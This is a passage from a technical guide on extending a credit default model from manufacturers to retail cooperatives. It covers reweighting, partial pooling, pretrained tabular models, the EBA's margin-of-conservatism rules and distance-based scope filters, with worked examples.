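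Fitting a slope as well as a shift would reveal the reversal, because the slope would be about −1. But it needs more defaults, and it still treats all firms with the same old PD alike. As Tasche notes, such recalibration assumes that the old PD captures all the information in the accounts about a firm's risk in the new population. Two cooperatives might both have an old PD of 2%, one because high sales offset its thin equity and one because it is average in every respect. If high sales don't protect shops, the first is riskier, but recalibration would still give both the same PD.

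### Refitting on reweighted data

When the default rate for given accounts is the same in both groups but the mix of accounts differs, the lender can refit the model with more weight on the manufacturers that resemble cooperatives. The procedure uses the density ratio introduced earlier:

1. Combine the accounts of the 1,000 manufacturers and the 400 cooperatives, and label each firm with its group.
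2. Train a classifier to estimate e, the chance that a firm with given accounts is a cooperative.
3. Give each manufacturer the weight w = e / (1 − e) × 1,000 / 400.
4. Refit the default model on the manufacturers with these weights.
5. Calculate the effective sample size, and inspect the firms with the largest weights.

If 100 of the manufacturers and 320 of the cooperatives are small firms with high sales, the classifier gives such firms a 76% chance of being a cooperative, and each of these manufacturers gets a weight of 8. The other 900 get 0.22 each. The effective sample size is

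n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

The effective number of defaults falls in the same proportion. If both kinds of manufacturer defaulted at 3%, the 30 defaults would count as fewer than five, and the three from small firms would carry 80% of the weight, so one misrecorded default could noticeably change the model.

Reweighting helps only if the formula is too simple to describe all firms. If a logistic formula described them all correctly, its weights would be the same for every group, and reweighting would only add noise. But Förstemann's weight on size was positive for micro firms and negative for large ones, so a single weight fitted to mostly large manufacturers is wrong for small shops. Refitting on the reweighted data moves that weight towards the value for small firms.

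If no manufacturer resembles the cooperatives, the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, and nearly all the weight falls on the few manufacturers closest to the cooperatives. The software still returns a fitted model, so the lender has to notice that it depends mostly on perhaps five firms. Someone who bought a model without its training data cannot reweight that data. *Bridging Data Gaps in Structural Fragility Modeling through Transfer Learning* (2026), on predicting damage to structures, handles that case by adjusting the source model's parameters to fit the few local observations available.

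Once the lender has outcomes for cooperatives, it can also fit both groups together, giving each manufacturer a fraction of a cooperative's weight. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) tested ways to choose the fraction in simulations where the old group's pattern rotated gradually away from the new group's. At small rotations, the old data helped. Under severe rotation, weighting every case equally did much worse than ignoring the old group, an effect researchers call negative transfer. Choosing the fraction by testing on held-out cases from the new group lowered it as the groups diverged, until only the new data was used. This method was somewhat less accurate than equal weights when the groups were identical. The lender's 14 defaults, split into five test portions, leave about three in each, too few to choose a fraction reliably.

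### Borrowing strength from the other firms

A group indicator is an input that equals 1 for cooperatives and 0 for all other firms. In a joint refit, it gives cooperatives their own constant, while the weights on equity, size and sales are estimated from all firms. Adding the product of the indicator and the equity ratio as an input would also give cooperatives their own weight on equity, but that is one more number to estimate from the same 14 defaults.

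Partial pooling uses the group's own estimate only as far as the data support it. Its weight is

B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s² is the squared standard error of the group's shift, roughly 1/defaults + 1/survivors, and τ is the typical size of the true shifts across groups. The table assumes τ = 0.4 and a pooled prediction of 2% for every firm.

| Firms in group | Defaults | Observed rate | Weight on the group's own estimate | PD after pooling |
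|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 68% | 2.9% |
| 4,000 | 140 | 3.5% | 96% | 3.4% |

Two defaults among 40 firms could easily be chance, so the method barely changes the estimated probability of default. With 140 defaults, it moves the estimate close to the observed rate. *Bridging Data Gaps in Structural Fragility Modeling through Transfer Learning* uses the same idea because recalibrating each small subgroup separately may be unstable.

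The weak point is τ, which the lender estimates from how much its known groups differ. With only eleven sectors, that estimate is rough. If cooperatives are more unusual than any of those sectors, pooling pulls their estimated PD towards a value that is wrong for them.

Defaults in other sectors also help show whether a group is risky or the year was bad, as in the outcome tests described earlier. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Multi-Sector Default Count Data Generates Posterior-Implied Copulas* (2026) forecast yearly defaults by sector. On its main score, a model with one common factor for all sectors beat one that treated each sector separately.

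Industry-relative ratios need no default data from the new group. They replace each figure with its distance from the industry average, measured in the industry's standard deviations. With average sales/assets of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 among shops, the cooperative's 3.2 is only 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.6 among manufacturers. If the average shop has an equity ratio of 0.20 and log assets of 13.2, with the same standard deviations as manufacturers, the cooperative's values for these become −0.67 and −0.2. The formula for manufacturers then gives a PD of 3.0% instead of 2.3%, mostly because the cooperative's high sales/assets now lowers the PD less.

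Measuring borrowers relative to their industry removes differences between industries that may matter. If every shop's equity falls in a recession, each keeps its relative position and the PDs stay the same. The lender can reduce this problem by adding an input for the industry's condition, such as its recent default rate. The relative scale also puts the cooperative close to the average manufacturer, so a distance score would accept it, although nobody has shown that the model works for shops.

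### Separate and pretrained models

A common rule of thumb is that a logistic regression needs about ten failures for each weight. A model with six inputs would need 60, which the lender would collect in a little over four years at 14 a year. Förstemann's model for agriculture had 22 failures and did worse than the pooled model. A model with two inputs, like the Italian one for cooperatives, needs only about 20 failures, but checking its AUC precisely takes hundreds.

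Large databases also contain few failures. *V4FinBench* (2026) contains about a million yearly records of companies in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, but only 3,054 of them are from one year before severe distress. Czech firms supply about 5% of the records, so at the average rate they would have about 160 such cases, or an average of 16 for each of ten sectors.

Splitting the data can therefore reduce accuracy more than it improves it. *Regional Heterogeneity and Firm Failure Prediction* fitted XGBoost to about 360,000 Romanian observations, and one pooled model beat separate regional models. Adding broad regions as an input improved the predictions, but adding counties did not improve them further. Regional models lost only a little accuracy when applied to other regions. These regions share the same laws and accounting rules, though, and the study counted a firm as failing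 when its equity turned negative. A firm's earlier accounts should predict negative equity more directly than they predict a default.

Transfer between sectors can fail completely. forumNordic's *SME Default Dynamics* summarises Hamid Cheraghali's 2025 dissertation at the University of Stavanger, in which a model trained on small non-financial firms had an AUC of about 0.50 on small financial firms. Shifting the log-odds cannot help in this case, because the model ranks these firms no better than chance. The reverse transfer worked better but was still poor. Sales and retained earnings mattered most for non-financial firms, while profits and the make-up of the balance sheet mattered most for financial ones. *Corporate Bankruptcy Prediction*, a review of 541 papers, found a lack of studies that compare models for small firms across economic settings.

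Tabular foundation models may need fewer failures to learn from, because they have already learned from artificial datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The best, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. The advantage was larger with only 750 cases (0.700 against 0.677, with logistic regression at 0.673), and with defaults removed until they made up only 0.25% of cases (0.718 against 0.683).

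Defaults were less sparse in these small samples than in the lender's. One of the sets, Taiwanese credit cards, has a 22% default rate, so 750 cases contain about 165 defaults. TabPFN-3 also underpredicted the default rate in all 14 sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was nearly unbiased. A lender that used TabPFN-3 to estimate probabilities of default would have to recalibrate it, which again requires outcomes.

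How researchers prepare the examples matters as much as which model they use. In *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?*, Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of TabPFN on the Central European data without further training. For predictions four years ahead, its AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.891 for XGBoost. In *V4FinBench*, the same team trained TabPFN further and gave it examples with about three distressed firms for every ten healthy ones. The resulting model matched or beat the tree-based methods on AUC at every horizon.

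If the model's probabilities reflect the 23% of distressed firms in its examples, they are too high for a population where the true rate is 0.3%. The prior-shift correction subtracts about 4.6 from the log-odds, which lowers a raw 80% to about 4%. *V4FinBench* reports how well the model ranks and classifies firms, but not whether its probabilities match observed rates.

The team also tested the further-trained model on about 78,000 yearly records of listed American companies, where its AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.818 for TabPFN without the Central European training. This is encouraging, since the countries, inputs and definitions of failure all differed. But the test compared only the two versions of TabPFN, and a model of this type predicts from labelled examples, presumably American ones here. The result therefore shows that training on foreign firms can improve predictions that also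 use a group's own outcomes, but not that it can replace those outcomes.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) found a similar limit in payment risk. It trained models on payment histories from one line of business, consumer shopping or small firms, then adapted them to the other with labelled cases. Pretraining on the other line of business beat no pretraining in all four comparisons. With 10% of the labels for small firms, pretraining on shopping histories caught 8.67% of the bad cases among the riskiest 0.5%, compared with 6.13% after pretraining on small firms' own histories. With 25% of the labels, the small firms' own histories were more useful. Small firms' histories averaged 7.8 events, against 29.5 for shopping, which may be why the richer shopping data helped more at first.

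Baesens and colleagues warn that pretraining can also do harm, and call for research on how to detect when a portfolio lies outside what the pretrained model has learned. Until such a test exists, a lender can check a pretrained model only by testing it on held-out firms from the group, as it would any other model.

### Adjustment and margin of conservatism

EU banks that calculate capital with their own estimates of the probability of default (PD) must by law correct for unrepresentative data. If a bank's data are so unrepresentative that they would bias the level of its PDs or make it more uncertain, paragraph 34 of the EBA's 2017 guidelines requires the bank to make an appropriate adjustment and add a margin of conservatism. The adjustment corrects the bias and can raise or lower the PD. The margin covers the remaining uncertainty and can only raise the PD.

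Paragraphs 36 to 43 divide the margin into three parts, which the bank adds together. Category A covers faults in data and methods, including external data that represent the bank's borrowers poorly. Category B covers changes in lending standards, markets or law, and borrowers whose key characteristics fall in a different range from those in the data. Category C is the ordinary statistical error of the estimate and must be above zero.

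A bank with the 400 cooperatives might calculate its PD as follows:

| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| PD from the manufacturers' model | 2.0 |
| Adjustment to the observed rate | +1.5 |
| Margin A: some accounts are out of date | +0.3 |
| Margin B: new applicants are larger than past ones | +0.2 |
| Margin C: one standard error of the observed rate | +0.9 |
| Final PD | 4.9 |

A and B are invented, and the guidelines don't specify how many standard errors C should be. They also call for PDs to match a long-run average, so the bank would have to adjust the 3.5% if it came from an unusually good or bad year. The bank can treat cooperatives as a separate calibration segment, the regulatory equivalent of a fitted shift, which keeps the common ranking and sets the level from the segment's own defaults.

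In its February discussion paper, the EBA (2026) suggested letting banks use a simpler method for A and B where the parts are hard to measure or might overlap. It also proposed standardising C, because banks calculate it differently and their methods can give counterintuitive or overly conservative results when defaults are rare, as in a small group of cooperatives.

A margin protects the bank's capital but does not correct the ranking of borrowers. In the reversed example, adding two points to every shop's PD leaves small shops below large ones, so the bank would still favour the wrong borrowers. The guidelines therefore also require a plan to correct the deficiencies within a reasonable time, and allow A and B to fall to zero once the bank has done so.

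### Widening the filter

The lender cannot test the new PD on the 14 defaults used to set it, because the model's average PD now matches them by construction. It should apply the adapted model to the next 400 cooperatives while the officer still makes the decisions, and compare the PDs with the outcomes. At 3.5% it would expect 14 defaults, and 21 or more would be a reason to keep the filter closed. It should also check small and large cooperatives separately.

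If the model passes, the lender can rewrite the scope rule for legal form, but only to admit the kind of firm it has tested the model on. For example, the rule could admit retail cooperatives with assets of 200,000 to 2 million euros, but not all cooperatives, because that would include housing cooperatives, which own buildings and have hardly any sales.

The distance score needs a new reference set, but the lender should keep a separate distance and cut-off for each group, and accept a firm only within the limits of its own group, rather than pool all 1,400 firms. Suppose that the cooperatives average 13.0 on log assets and 3.2 on sales/assets, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, and that the two inputs are uncorrelated within each group. A firm with log assets of 15.5, typical of a manufacturer, and sales/assets of 3.2, typical of a cooperative, has a D² of 13.0 from the manufacturers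 and 6.25 from the cooperatives, both above the limit of 6.0 for two inputs. Its D² from the pooled data is only 4.8, because adding the cooperatives shifts the centre and widens the spread. With the pooled data, the lender would therefore accept a kind of firm that neither group contains.
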